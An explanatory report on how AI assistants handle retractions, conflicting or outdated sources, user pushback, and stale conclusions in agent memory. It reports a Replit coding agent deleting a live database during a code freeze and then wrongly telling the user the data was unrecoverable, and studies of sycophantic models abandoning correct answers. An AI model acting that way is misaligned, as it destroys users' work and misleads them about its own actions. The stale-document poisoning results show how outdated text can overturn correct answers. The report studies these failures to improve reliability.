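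By the last round, 92 of the 96 articles in the first group contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the second, but the number endorsing the claim fell from 22 to 14. The writers had become more cautious and often attributed the claim to other people, but they still passed on every detail the next writer needed to repeat it.

The increase was small, and one model, Kimi-K2.6, accounted for six of the seven additional articles. False claims were also common in both groups from the start, because the writers' outside sources favoured the false version by three to one. With more accurate sources, the effect could be quite different.

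Liu also tried editing the false detail out of some earlier articles before passing them on. In one example, a false report placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington, and Liu replaced the city with a vague phrase. The next article named Houston anyway, because the writer's other sources still did. Across the 12 facts, the editing made almost no difference.

Correcting one copy of an error does little while others still circulate, as happens with wire stories. An assistant that counts how many pages support a claim could mistake copies of one error for independent agreement. Checking the official record avoids this problem because the result does not depend on the number of copies.

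### Repairing weights or supplying labels

For most corrections, the evidence favours supplying a label when the assistant answers. A company can add a retraction to its database in a day, and every model that uses the database can then take it into account. The company can also reverse the change if a journal reinstates a paper, as happened with one paper in Thelwall and colleagues' first set. Current unlearning methods require further training, work unreliably and may damage the model's other knowledge.

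A label also lets the assistant explain what happened. If a developer erased every trace of the supplement trial, the assistant could no longer tell the patient that the trial had existed or that the journal had retracted it, so it couldn't write the correction the patient needs. Making the assistant forget a claim is therefore the wrong goal when it is answering someone who already believes that claim.

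Retraction labels can't help when an answer cites no source, and they are only as complete as the retraction records they rely on. AI tools can also fail to pass them on to the user. Tay found that the scite assistant and Primo Research Assistant could summarise a paper without a warning even when it was correctly marked as retracted.

A company can reduce these problems by making the assistant look up sources for medical and legal questions, then using ordinary software to check each source and add the warning. Tay recommends using such software to mark citations, so that the warning does not depend on the model.

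Weights still matter, especially for models that run offline. The most practical time to fix them is before training the next model, when developers can remove, replace or label texts that have since been corrected or retracted. Gracia proposes linking each document in a training collection to its corrigendum or retraction notice. Nobody has yet shown that such labels change what a model learns, but the experiment would be fairly easy to run because the official records are already machine-readable. People who have already downloaded a model would still have to install the new version or give the old one access to current records.

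## Search assistants whose sources disagree

A retraction database can show whether a journal has withdrawn a paper, but most questions have no official register to check. A search assistant usually fetches several web pages, and if they disagree, it needs a way to choose between them.

The simplest rule, using the newest page, can bring back a retracted claim. Suppose the patient asks about the supplement again in late June. The search returns a March news story about the trial, the journal's retraction notice from early June, and a shop's product page, updated the day before, that still advertises the trial's result. The shop's page is the newest, so an assistant following the rule would repeat that result.

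### Why the newest page can be wrong

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, built a test that includes misleading pages newer than the page with the right answer. One example concerns the record for Album of the Year wins. Before February 2024, two people shared the record with four wins each, and an unreliable site could republish that claim in 2026. Another 2026 page might say that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which answers a narrower question.

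The two most similar earlier tests did not detect this problem because nearly all their misleading pages were older than the correct ones. A model could therefore pass by always choosing the newest page.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the cause of each wrong answer. They checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, then tested the model with that evidence alone and with the evidence mixed in with the other pages. The two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 70% and 65% of the questions correctly. Their main weakness was being misled by conflicting pages even when they had all the evidence they needed.

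Dates can mislead. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing the text. All seven models favoured the passages with newer dates. The average date in the top half of their rankings moved forward by four to fifteen months, depending on the model and the set of passages. The shop might therefore gain an advantage just by changing the date on its page.

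An assistant may also read an old copy of a page that has since changed. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports a test of four companies' search services on 90 public web pages. Anthropic's service gave outdated answers for 20 pages, compared with three misses in a control test. The differences for OpenAI, Google and xAI could be due to chance. Citations did not help users spot the problem, because they appeared whether or not the service had read the page.

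Old pages can still be right. A 2010 page about a law that hasn't changed since can be as accurate as one written last week. The assistant therefore needs to check whether a page's content still applies, and the publication date alone can't settle that.

Language models are poor at using dates to work out which source is current. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed. A single outdated document overturned 30% of the answers that a Llama model had got right without it, and 37% of those that a Qwen model had. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%.

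For 50 of the questions, the researchers kept the old document and changed only the date the question was asked. The document was valid on one date and outdated on the other, but the models' answers changed little. When the prompt included the date the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Gracia's labelled corrections of EU laws had a similar effect.

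It is therefore better for the assistant to use the source that applies to the date and situation in the question. Publishers can help by stating on each page when a rule starts and ends.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Sources can also disagree for reasons unrelated to time. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five situations and describes the answer each one calls for.

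| Situation | Example query | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, since the result depends on the city |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally |
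| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the current figure and, optionally, mention the older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones |

One way to tell complementary information from conflicting opinions is to ask whether the same person could accept all the answers at once. A person can accept that driving is faster in one city and the bus is faster in another, but not that fasting is both advisable and inadvisable for the same patient.

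These answers suit someone asking for the first time. For a returning user such as the patient, the assistant should always mention the older figure or the inaccurate source if an earlier answer relied on it.

### How models handle each kind

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 queries from existing datasets that were likely to turn up sources that disagree. Most came with the top ten Google results, and the rest with evidence from an earlier dataset that had also used Google. Two annotators independently read the relevant part of each page and assigned the query to one of the five situations. They then resolved their disagreements, and a third annotator reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in five.

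The researchers then asked six models to answer from the same pages. With ordinary instructions, 59–68% of the answers were of the right kind. When the prompt named the correct situation, this rose to 88–91%, an average gain of 24 percentage points. When the models had to predict the situation first, the average gain was only nine points, because they often predicted wrongly. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted the situation correctly 65% of the time.

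The table shows the percentage of suitable answers from the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering.

| Situation | Ordinary instructions | Model predicts the situation first | Prompt names the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |

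Naming the situation in the prompt helped most with conflicting opinions, where the model had often presented only one side or heavily favoured one. It helped least with outdated information and misinformation, which matter most for corrections. Even when the model was told what was wrong with the sources, about one in five of its answers was unsuitable.

Many unsuitable answers still contained the right fact. With ordinary instructions, 87–92% of answers to questions with one correct answer included that correct answer. One response about visitors to the International Space Station gave two totals as if the sources disagreed, when one total was just older. A user can't tell from such an answer that the lower number was once correct but is now out of date.

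An AI model judged whether each answer was suitable and agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 examples. All the models are now old, and five cases are too few to show how models handle misinformation.

### Detecting why the sources disagree

Since naming the situation helps, an assistant could quickly check which situation it faces before answering. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 "decision models", which choose between fixed options instead of writing text and cost at most 41 cents per thousand queries. They identified the situation correctly for 50–67% of 406 queries from Cattan and colleagues. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer and more expensive language model, was correct for 70%.

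Removing every publication date did not measurably change accuracy. The models seemed to identify outdated pages from conflicting values and from wording such as "former" or "as of". If so, they would have trouble detecting an old claim republished without such wording.

To create more cases of misinformation, Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and changed one page in each to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported misinformation in 52% of these cases and in 3% of the unaltered ones. The decision models detected between 7% and 67%, but the two that detected the most also wrongly flagged 18% and 22% of the unaltered cases.

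Predicting the situation first improved the final answers only slightly. The share of suitable answers rose from 87.9% without a prediction to 91.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash made one, and to 95.3% when the prompt named the correct situation. A second AI judge found no improvement from the predictions, but did find one when the prompt named the correct situation. Current detectors may therefore be too inaccurate to help much.

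### Ranking the sources

Once a system knows why its sources disagree, it still has to decide how to answer. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three strategies. It presents differing opinions side by side. If the sources describe different periods, it prefers the latest source and notes how the answer has changed. For factual contradictions, a language model scores each page from 0 to 1 on five criteria: authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency.

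The weight of each criterion depends on how much the pages differ on it:

Weight = (1 − E) ÷ (the sum of 1 − E over all five criteria)

Here E is the entropy of the pages' scores, which is 1 if every page has the same score and lower if the scores are uneven. A criterion on which all the pages score equally therefore has no weight. The system then compares each page with an ideal page, which has the best score on every criterion, and with a worst possible one:

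Closeness = distance from the worst ÷ (distance from the worst + distance from the ideal)

The method selects the page with the highest closeness. On 200 factual contradictions, it chose the same source as human judges 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a language model choosing directly and 71.2% for the same method with equal weights. The method gave authority and recency the largest weights.

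The weak point is the consistency criterion, which Wang and colleagues admit can favour an incorrect majority. Suppose an official page scores 0.8 for authority and 0.2 for consistency, while two copies of the same error each score 0.5 for authority and 0.9 for consistency. If these were the only criteria, consistency would get about 85% of the weight, because the consistency scores differ more than the authority scores. The copies would then have a closeness above 0.9, and the official page below 0.1.

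The other criteria in the full system would reduce this effect. But leaving out the consistency criterion lowered accuracy by only 2.1%, so dropping it seems safer for questions with an official answer. The strategy for sources from different periods could also fail. If the system mistook the disagreement for a change over time, it would choose the shop's newly updated page.

Repetition also influences language models. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models that had preferred a credible source to a social media post sided with the social media version when two posts supported it. Repetition had an even stronger effect when the text named no sources. Telling Qwen models to consider credibility reduced the problem.

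### Full Fact's before-and-after test

In August 2026 the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact reported a test of how the appearance of a reliable source affects AI answers. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims shortly before publishing their own fact checks, then asked again afterwards.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 of them before publication and six after. Some involved several models. It did not report how many questions it asked, so these figures don't give an error rate.

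Assistants often corrected their answers after a fact check was published. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all treated a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real, and all three corrected themselves once the fact check was online, but only when asked. Grok also used Full Fact's article to correct its answer about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to describe the image as real. In another case, Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, then wrongly said that he was not the mayor of New York.

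OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its API, the connection through which other software uses its models, instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks could already have been online, so the result is weak evidence of what users were told before then.

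### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Questions about voting rules are hard for search assistants because the rules vary by place and change between elections. States United's *AI and Elections* warns that an answer for the wrong year or state can make a voter miss a deadline.

Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search services in a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on the study. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers contained a mistake that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

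Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG did part of the research through an API. IFPG said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. OpenAI called "the experiment described" unrepresentative because it was designed to elicit a particular response. OpenAI seems to have been referring to NPR's separate test, in which reporters pressed chatbots for lists of candidates, so its reply doesn't address the 13.9% figure. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

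*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an earlier study, found a similar error rate. The researchers tested six models in June on questions about ten states, in English and Spanish. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of the English ones. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so error rates may be lower elsewhere. They reached five of the six models through APIs and asked each question only once.

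More citations did not mean more accurate answers. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources, and Gemini, which cited the most. But only a third of the answers with no citations were complete.

### One deadline worked through

Arizona voters whose signature officials cannot verify have a few days after the election to confirm, or "cure", it. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked AI models about this, seven of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a deadline of five business days after Election Day. That was the rule for elections that included a federal office until the law HB 2785 changed it to five calendar days for the 2024–2026 election cycles.

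Suppose a voter asked on 4 November 2026, the day after the midterms. The deadline was Sunday 8 November under the current rule of five calendar days, but would have been Tuesday 10 November under the old rule of five business days. A voter who relied on the old rule and contacted the election office on Monday 9 November would have been too late.

The assistant should rely first on HB 2785, because it states which elections it covers, and then check the current instructions from state or county election officials. The assistant can't choose between the two rules by authority alone, since both came from the Arizona legislature. The date of a page and the number of pages that agree can't settle the question either, because several voter guides published in October 2026 could have copied the old rule.

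A good answer might read:

> For the 3 November 2026 election, the last day to confirm your signature is Sunday 8 November. Some websites say you have five business days, which would be Tuesday 10 November, but a temporary law, HB 2785, changed that to five calendar days for this election. I suggest contacting your county election office today to ask how to confirm your signature and when the office closes.

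The answer gives a date because a voter told "five days" would have to guess how to count them. It mentions the other deadline because the voter may well see it elsewhere, and explains why that deadline is wrong so that the two don't seem equally good.

If the assistant could not find out which rule applied, it should say so and recommend acting by 8 November, which meets either deadline. If a voter asked on 9 November, it should tell them to call the election office immediately, rather than say they had definitely missed their chance.

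The right answer may change again after the 2026 elections, when the old rule should return unless the legislature extends or replaces the temporary law. If it does return, an assistant that always preferred the newer law would give the wrong deadline, and a page written before 2024 could be right.

Suppose the assistant had told this voter in October, based on an outdated source, that the deadline was 10 November. Because the rule was already five calendar days at that time, the correction should begin by saying that the October answer was wrong, not that the deadline has changed.

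## Chatbots told that a premise was wrong or an answer mistaken

Sometimes the user learns of a problem first and tells the assistant. The patient might write in June that the journal has retracted the supplement trial, or just that the March answer was wrong. The assistant has to decide how much of its answer to change. Researchers have found that models often drop a sound answer when one of the reasons for it is removed, and sometimes give up a correct answer because the user objects.

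### Withdrawing a premise and denying it

Suppose the supplement is vitamin D, and the assistant recommended it because a trial had reported weight loss and a blood test had shown that the patient was deficient. When the journal retracts the trial, the assistant should stop citing it, but the deficiency is still a good reason to take the supplement. If the assistant told the patient to stop, it would be treating the retraction as evidence against vitamin D.

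Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson formalised this distinction in 1985. In their theory, known as AGM after their initials, a person's beliefs form a set, K, that includes everything that follows logically from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three ways to change the set:

| Change | What happens to the set | In the supplement example |
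|---|---|---|
| Expansion, K + p | Add p and remove nothing | A first trial reports weight loss |
| Contraction, K ÷ p | Remove p and add nothing | The journal retracts the trial |
| Revision, K * p | Add p and remove beliefs that conflict with it | A better trial finds no weight loss |

Contraction removes "the supplement causes weight loss" from the person's set of beliefs without adding "the supplement does not cause weight loss". It should also lose as little information as possible, according to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), and removing a belief the person never held should change nothing.

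Removing one belief can still require removing others. If the assistant drops the trial's result but keeps believing a newspaper article that reported it, the article still implies the result. The assistant must also drop the article's claim, but it can keep the blood test.

### The priority experiment

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models keep an answer that has lost one of its supports. In the simplest task, the model must choose the one of three candidates who has priority or, if none does, the one with the highest score.

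In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model should choose B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B still has the highest score, so the answer should still be B. In a matching set of cases, they swap B's score with another candidate's, so withdrawing the priority should change the answer.

| Scores | Right answer while B has priority | Right answer after the withdrawal |
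|---|---|---|
| A 7, B 9, C 5 | B | B |
| A 9, B 7, C 5 | B | A |

The general rule is to delete the withdrawn items from the evidence and work out the answer again from the rest. The researchers adapted three existing tests in the same way. The question in bAbI is where a person is after a series of movements, and in FOLIO and ProofWriter it is whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. For example, if Anne is blue and kind, and all blue people and all kind people are quiet, then Anne is still quiet after "Anne is blue" is withdrawn, because she is kind.

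The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model's first answer stayed in the context when it answered again. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when the models answered directly and when they first wrote a brief reason.

| Test | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stand: direct | Answer should stand: with reason | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reason |
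|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

In the priority task, every model chose correctly at first, but after the withdrawal they kept a still-correct answer less than half the time. When the answer should change, they were right 93.1% of the time, but this probably overstates how well they understood the rule. A model that took the withdrawal to mean "don't choose B" would get all of those cases right without understanding the rule, and would get every case where B should stay wrong. Qwen3 14B came close to this pattern, scoring 100% when the answer should change and 17.1% when it should stand.

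Some of the written reasons contained this mistake. After candidate B lost its priority, the model dropped it from the comparison and chose between the other two. This goes beyond treating the withdrawn premise as false, because B would still have won on score even if the researchers had said it had no priority.

The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer in 91.1% of the priority cases where it should have. Larger models did not always do better, since Qwen3 4B kept the right answer in 29.2% of these cases, more than the 14B version did.

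Writing a reason first helped the models on all four tests, and raised the score on the priority task from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stand. Instructions helped much less. The best ones told five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence, in words such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." They added 8.6 percentage points on the priority task but only 3.2 on average across the four tests, compared with 1.4 for general advice to be accurate. Telling people to ignore retracted draws likewise did not solve the problem in the experiment with coloured balls.

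Training had the largest effect. Park and colleagues trained the same five models further on examples of each task. When the answer should stand, average accuracy rose by 32 to 53 points, depending on the task, and Qwen3 14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the priority task. But models trained only on the priority task gained 2 to 6 points on the other three, and Llama lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. The models may have learned to handle priorities more than to reassess evidence.

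All ten models are small by current standards, and nobody seems to have published the same test on the strongest ones. Because written reasoning helped so much, a leading model that reasons at length would probably do well on the priority task. But that would not show that it can reassess a medical recommendation with several partly overlapping reasons, which is much harder.

When a trial behind a medical answer is retracted, the answer often should stand. Xu and colleagues recalculated meta-analyses without their retracted trials, and the conclusions held in about four-fifths of them. An assistant that dropped every conclusion linked to a retracted trial would therefore discard many that the remaining trials still support.

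### Users who dispute a correct answer

Models may change their answers when a user says "that's wrong," even though the evidence has not changed. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when the users are mistaken.

In *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London examined how chatbots respond when told their answers are wrong. According to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News article republished by Global Issues, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence.

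Every model changed some answers under pressure from users. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed. Under pressure, some models even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. The figure is a share of the changed answers, not of all the correct answers the models gave, although a remark by the report's lead author, Leona Verdadero, could suggest otherwise.

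Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found that models almost never gave up simple facts under pressure from a user. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. Each model answered a question, and then the user pushed a particular answer or opinion three times. Where a correct answer existed, the user always pushed a wrong one. The table shows how often the model's last reply endorsed the user's answer or opinion, excluding conversations in which the model had agreed from the start.

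| What the user pushed | Final replies that endorsed it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an easily checked factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to rule out | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| The user's own choice about their wellbeing | 77.0% |

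One puzzle might be to work out which pet the Dane owns. A model can reject "dog" immediately if a single clue rules it out, but checking takes much more work if the model has to combine a dozen clues. When 12 or 16 clues were needed, models adopted the wrong answer 48% of the time.

Most of these models gave way mainly on puzzles they couldn't reliably solve. Among the harder puzzles, they gave way in 35.5% of conversations about ones they could rarely solve, but in only 3.5% of conversations about ones they usually solved. A model with no firm answer seems to follow a user who sounds certain. Admitting that it can't tell would be more useful.

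The researchers then ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna again with reasoning at its maximum. Neither adopted a wrong answer in any of 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations. This count excludes replies to some of the largest problems, where Claude ran out of space, so the result does not cover all the hardest cases. With more reasoning, Claude also endorsed fewer personal choices (25.2%, down from 44.2%), while GPT-5.6 Luna's rate stayed around 90%.

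The two studies are hard to reconcile on facts. A drop of over 30 points is far larger than a concession rate of 1.3%, and fabricated evidence can't explain most of the gap, because most of the climate answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. The climate questions may have been harder to check than the basic science and civics questions in Yang and colleagues' study, or the 15 models may have included weaker ones. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) also reports that models did not shift towards false balance when users expressed scepticism about consensus science. Models therefore don't always abandon facts when a user objects.

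Developers may have given less attention to this problem than to harmful content. *SPINE* (2026), which tested models under sustained pressure, points out that safety training penalises a model for endorsing stereotypes, but no equivalent objective teaches it to defend a correct fact against a persistent user. Models that resisted pressure better were also more likely to return to the right answer after giving way, though a user who leaves after the first concession won't see the corrected answer.

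How the user argues seems to matter little. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, chatbots agreed in 15.0% of conversations when the user simply repeated the claim, compared with 12.9% for bad arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals. Of the concessions that lasted to the end, 84% came right after the first push. The patient may therefore get a more reliable answer by asking "What is the current status of this trial?" than by saying that the March answer was wrong.

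### Changing for evidence and not for insistence

An assistant has to avoid both failures, but fixing one could easily make the other worse. A model trained to hold firm whenever a user objects may ignore a real retraction, while anyone can talk a model out of a correct answer if it was trained to accept every correction.

Some measures of sycophancy also combine changes that correct an answer with changes that make it wrong. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) cites SycEval, a 2025 test in which leading models gave way in 58% of cases. SycEval distinguishes progressive changes, from a wrong answer to a right one, from regressive changes, from right to wrong, but the overall rate includes both. A high rate could therefore partly reflect users successfully correcting the model.

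The right response depends on what the user's message adds to the evidence. Here are four messages that the patient might send in June, assuming that the assistant can look up the paper and its status:

| The patient's message | What the assistant finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure that trial found no benefit." | The paper reports a benefit, and the journal has not retracted it | Keep its description of the trial and show the patient the relevant result |
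| "You misread the trial. Look at the main result." | The paper reports no benefit | Say that the March answer was false, and correct it |
| "The journal has retracted the trial." | A retraction notice | Stop relying on the trial, then reassess the recommendation from the remaining evidence |
| "The journal has retracted the trial." | No retraction in current records | Say so, and ask where the patient saw the news |

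The last two messages are identical, so the assistant can't choose the right response from the wording alone. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, every retraction was genuine and the model only had to act on it. A model trained to do that could be misled by a user who had confused two trials or wanted to discredit one. When a user reports a retraction, a deployed assistant should therefore check the official record before accepting it.

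The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that such a check would also reduce sycophancy, since models rarely gave way when they could easily verify the answer. Looking up a retraction is easier than combining 12 clues. But they tested models without search or other tools, so the effect still needs testing in an assistant that has them.

If the records are unavailable, the assistant could give a conditional answer, such as "If the journal has retracted the trial, I would no longer rely on it, but your blood test would still be a reason to take vitamin D." That way, the assistant neither dismisses the patient's news nor accepts it without evidence.

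### Models' accounts of their own mistakes

When an answer turns out to be wrong, the user may ask the assistant what happened, and the explanation can be wrong too. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes.

According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent then told him that Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, could not recover the database and that all earlier versions were gone. Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Either way, the agent was wrong to say that the data was lost.

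Anyone who checked Replit's quick-start guide could have caught the mistake, since The Stack pointed out that the guide described a rollback that covered database changes. A user who trusted the agent more than the guide might have given up on data that was still recoverable. The agent made this mistake in an account that frankly admitted fault, so such an admission doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Asking it again could not have settled which, because a language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other answer, from its weights and context. If the context has no record of the available backups, a statement about them is largely a guess. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that models' explanations can misstate what led to their answers.

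Models can also misjudge when they need to recheck the evidence. Park and colleagues asked their models whether they needed to do this after a withdrawal. On FOLIO and ProofWriter, the models reported less need when the answer should stand, even though they made the most mistakes in those cases.

A sycophantic model that abandons a correct answer when challenged will often apologise, and if the user asks why it made the mistake, it may well invent a cause for an error it didn't make. A company that treated these apologies as error reports would end up changing answers that were right.

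After the Replit incident, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, a better rollback system and a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures limit the damage without relying on the agent's account. An investigator also needs a log of the commands the agent ran and their results, recorded by ordinary software that the agent can't edit.

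The log of the March answer to the patient should include its text, the model version, and copies of the pages the assistant fetched, with the time of each fetch. The model that answers in June may be a newer one that took no part in the March conversation, in which case the log would be its only record of what happened. The saved copy of the paper would show whether the assistant misread the trial or accurately described a flawed one. Without a log, the assistant can still explain what is wrong with the old answer, but it should say it does not know how the mistake happened.

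## Agent memory: correcting a fact and the conclusions drawn from it

When a user withdraws a premise during a conversation, the model usually still has the other evidence in its context. An agent that reads its notes weeks later may find only the conclusion. Suppose a company's purchasing assistant stores the facts that a supplier is certified and has passed an audit. The assistant concludes from these facts that the supplier qualifies for orders and saves that conclusion to avoid repeating the work.

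If a colleague later corrects the certification record, the note "this supplier qualifies" stays as it was because it is a separate entry. The note may not mention certification, so a search for notes about certification could easily miss it.

### Storing the reasons with the conclusion

AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) described a program that stores a justification with each belief and uses these justifications to update the beliefs when someone retracts an assumption. Doyle published a fuller account in 1979. McAllester (1990) explains in *Truth Maintenance* that the program was an independent module that managed beliefs for other problem-solving software.

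Suppose the company's rule is that a supplier qualifies if it is certified or audited. A truth-maintenance system stores two justifications for "qualifies", one for each fact. If the certification turns out to be false, the system discards that justification but keeps the conclusion because the audit still supports it. If the audit record also turns out to be false, no justification remains, so the system drops the conclusion and then checks everything based on it, such as a plan to place the spring order with this supplier.

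The system must also avoid circular support. If the assistant wrote a supplier report from its own note, the report can't count as independent evidence for the note.

A justification can also rest on the absence of information, as in "assume the supplier is solvent unless there is evidence to the contrary". A new bankruptcy notice removes the conclusion, even though nobody has corrected an old fact.

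*An Assumption Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) extended the approach by labelling each conclusion with the alternative sets of assumptions that support it. Under the "or" rule, "qualifies" has two sets, {certified} and {audited}. If the rule required both, "qualifies" would have one set, {certified, audited}. The labels show immediately whether a conclusion survives a correction, but the number of sets can grow very quickly.

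In these systems, the program that drew the conclusions also supplied the justifications. A language model often saves a sentence without a justification, so a modern memory system has to record the justification as the model works or reconstruct it afterwards.

### A record that misses the second correction

To save work, a designer might use a but-for test, which links a conclusion to a fact only if changing that fact alone would have changed the result. This test fails in the supplier example. The certification and the audit are both recorded as true, and either is enough to support the conclusion, so changing just one would not change the result. The system therefore records no links.

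The table shows what happens if the company then finds that both facts were wrong.

| Links stored with "qualifies" | After the certification is corrected | After the audit record is corrected too |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | Rechecked, and still right | Rechecked and withdrawn |
| Only facts that pass the but-for test (none) | Not rechecked, but still right | Not rechecked, and now wrong |
| One sufficient fact (certification) | Rechecked, still right, and now linked to the audit | Rechecked and withdrawn |

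A but-for record therefore looks reliable after the first correction and fails at the next one.

If the rule requires both facts and both are recorded as true, each passes the but-for test, because losing either one would disqualify the supplier. The system therefore links both to the conclusion, and the first correction rightly removes it. But the problem returns if both facts are initially recorded as false. Changing either one alone would not qualify the supplier, so the system records no links. If the company later learns that the supplier was both certified and audited all along, the note will still exclude it.

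### Which conclusions need repair

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, distinguish three sets of conclusions that a correction might affect:

- all the dependants of the corrected fact, meaning every stored conclusion that used it directly or through another conclusion;
- the dependants whose right answer changes;
- the dependants whose stored answer is now wrong.

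In the supplier example, "qualifies" belongs only to the set of all dependants after the first correction, but to all three sets after the second.

The last two sets differ when the model made a mistake at the start. Suppose it had wrongly stored "does not qualify" while both facts were recorded as true. Correcting the certification to false would not change the right answer, because the audit would still be enough, but the stored answer would still be wrong and need repair. If the audit record were also corrected to false, the stored answer would happen to be right.

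To test how much a system needs to record, Chae and colleagues generated 50 histories for a simulated supply-chain assistant. In each history, the assistant received 24 yes-or-no facts about invented companies, ports and factories, one at a time. Six of the facts were wrong, and the experimenters corrected each one 20 steps after it arrived. Meanwhile, GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek Flash used the facts to answer questions and stored its answers. Each basic question used four facts and a rule such as "at least two of these four", and later questions built on earlier answers, up to five levels deep. After the last correction, the experimenters asked the questions again.

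On 462 test questions asked after a correction, accuracy was 0.907 when memory held both the corrected fact and the stale conclusion. Removing the stale conclusion raised accuracy to 0.996. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same form gave 0.991, so the improvement came from removing the wrong content rather than from shortening the prompt.

Only about a quarter of all dependants needed repair. With DeepSeek, which made no initial mistakes, 682 of the 2,630 dependants affected by the corrections were stale. These figures count a conclusion once for each correction above it.

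### Why half of the dependants can be enough

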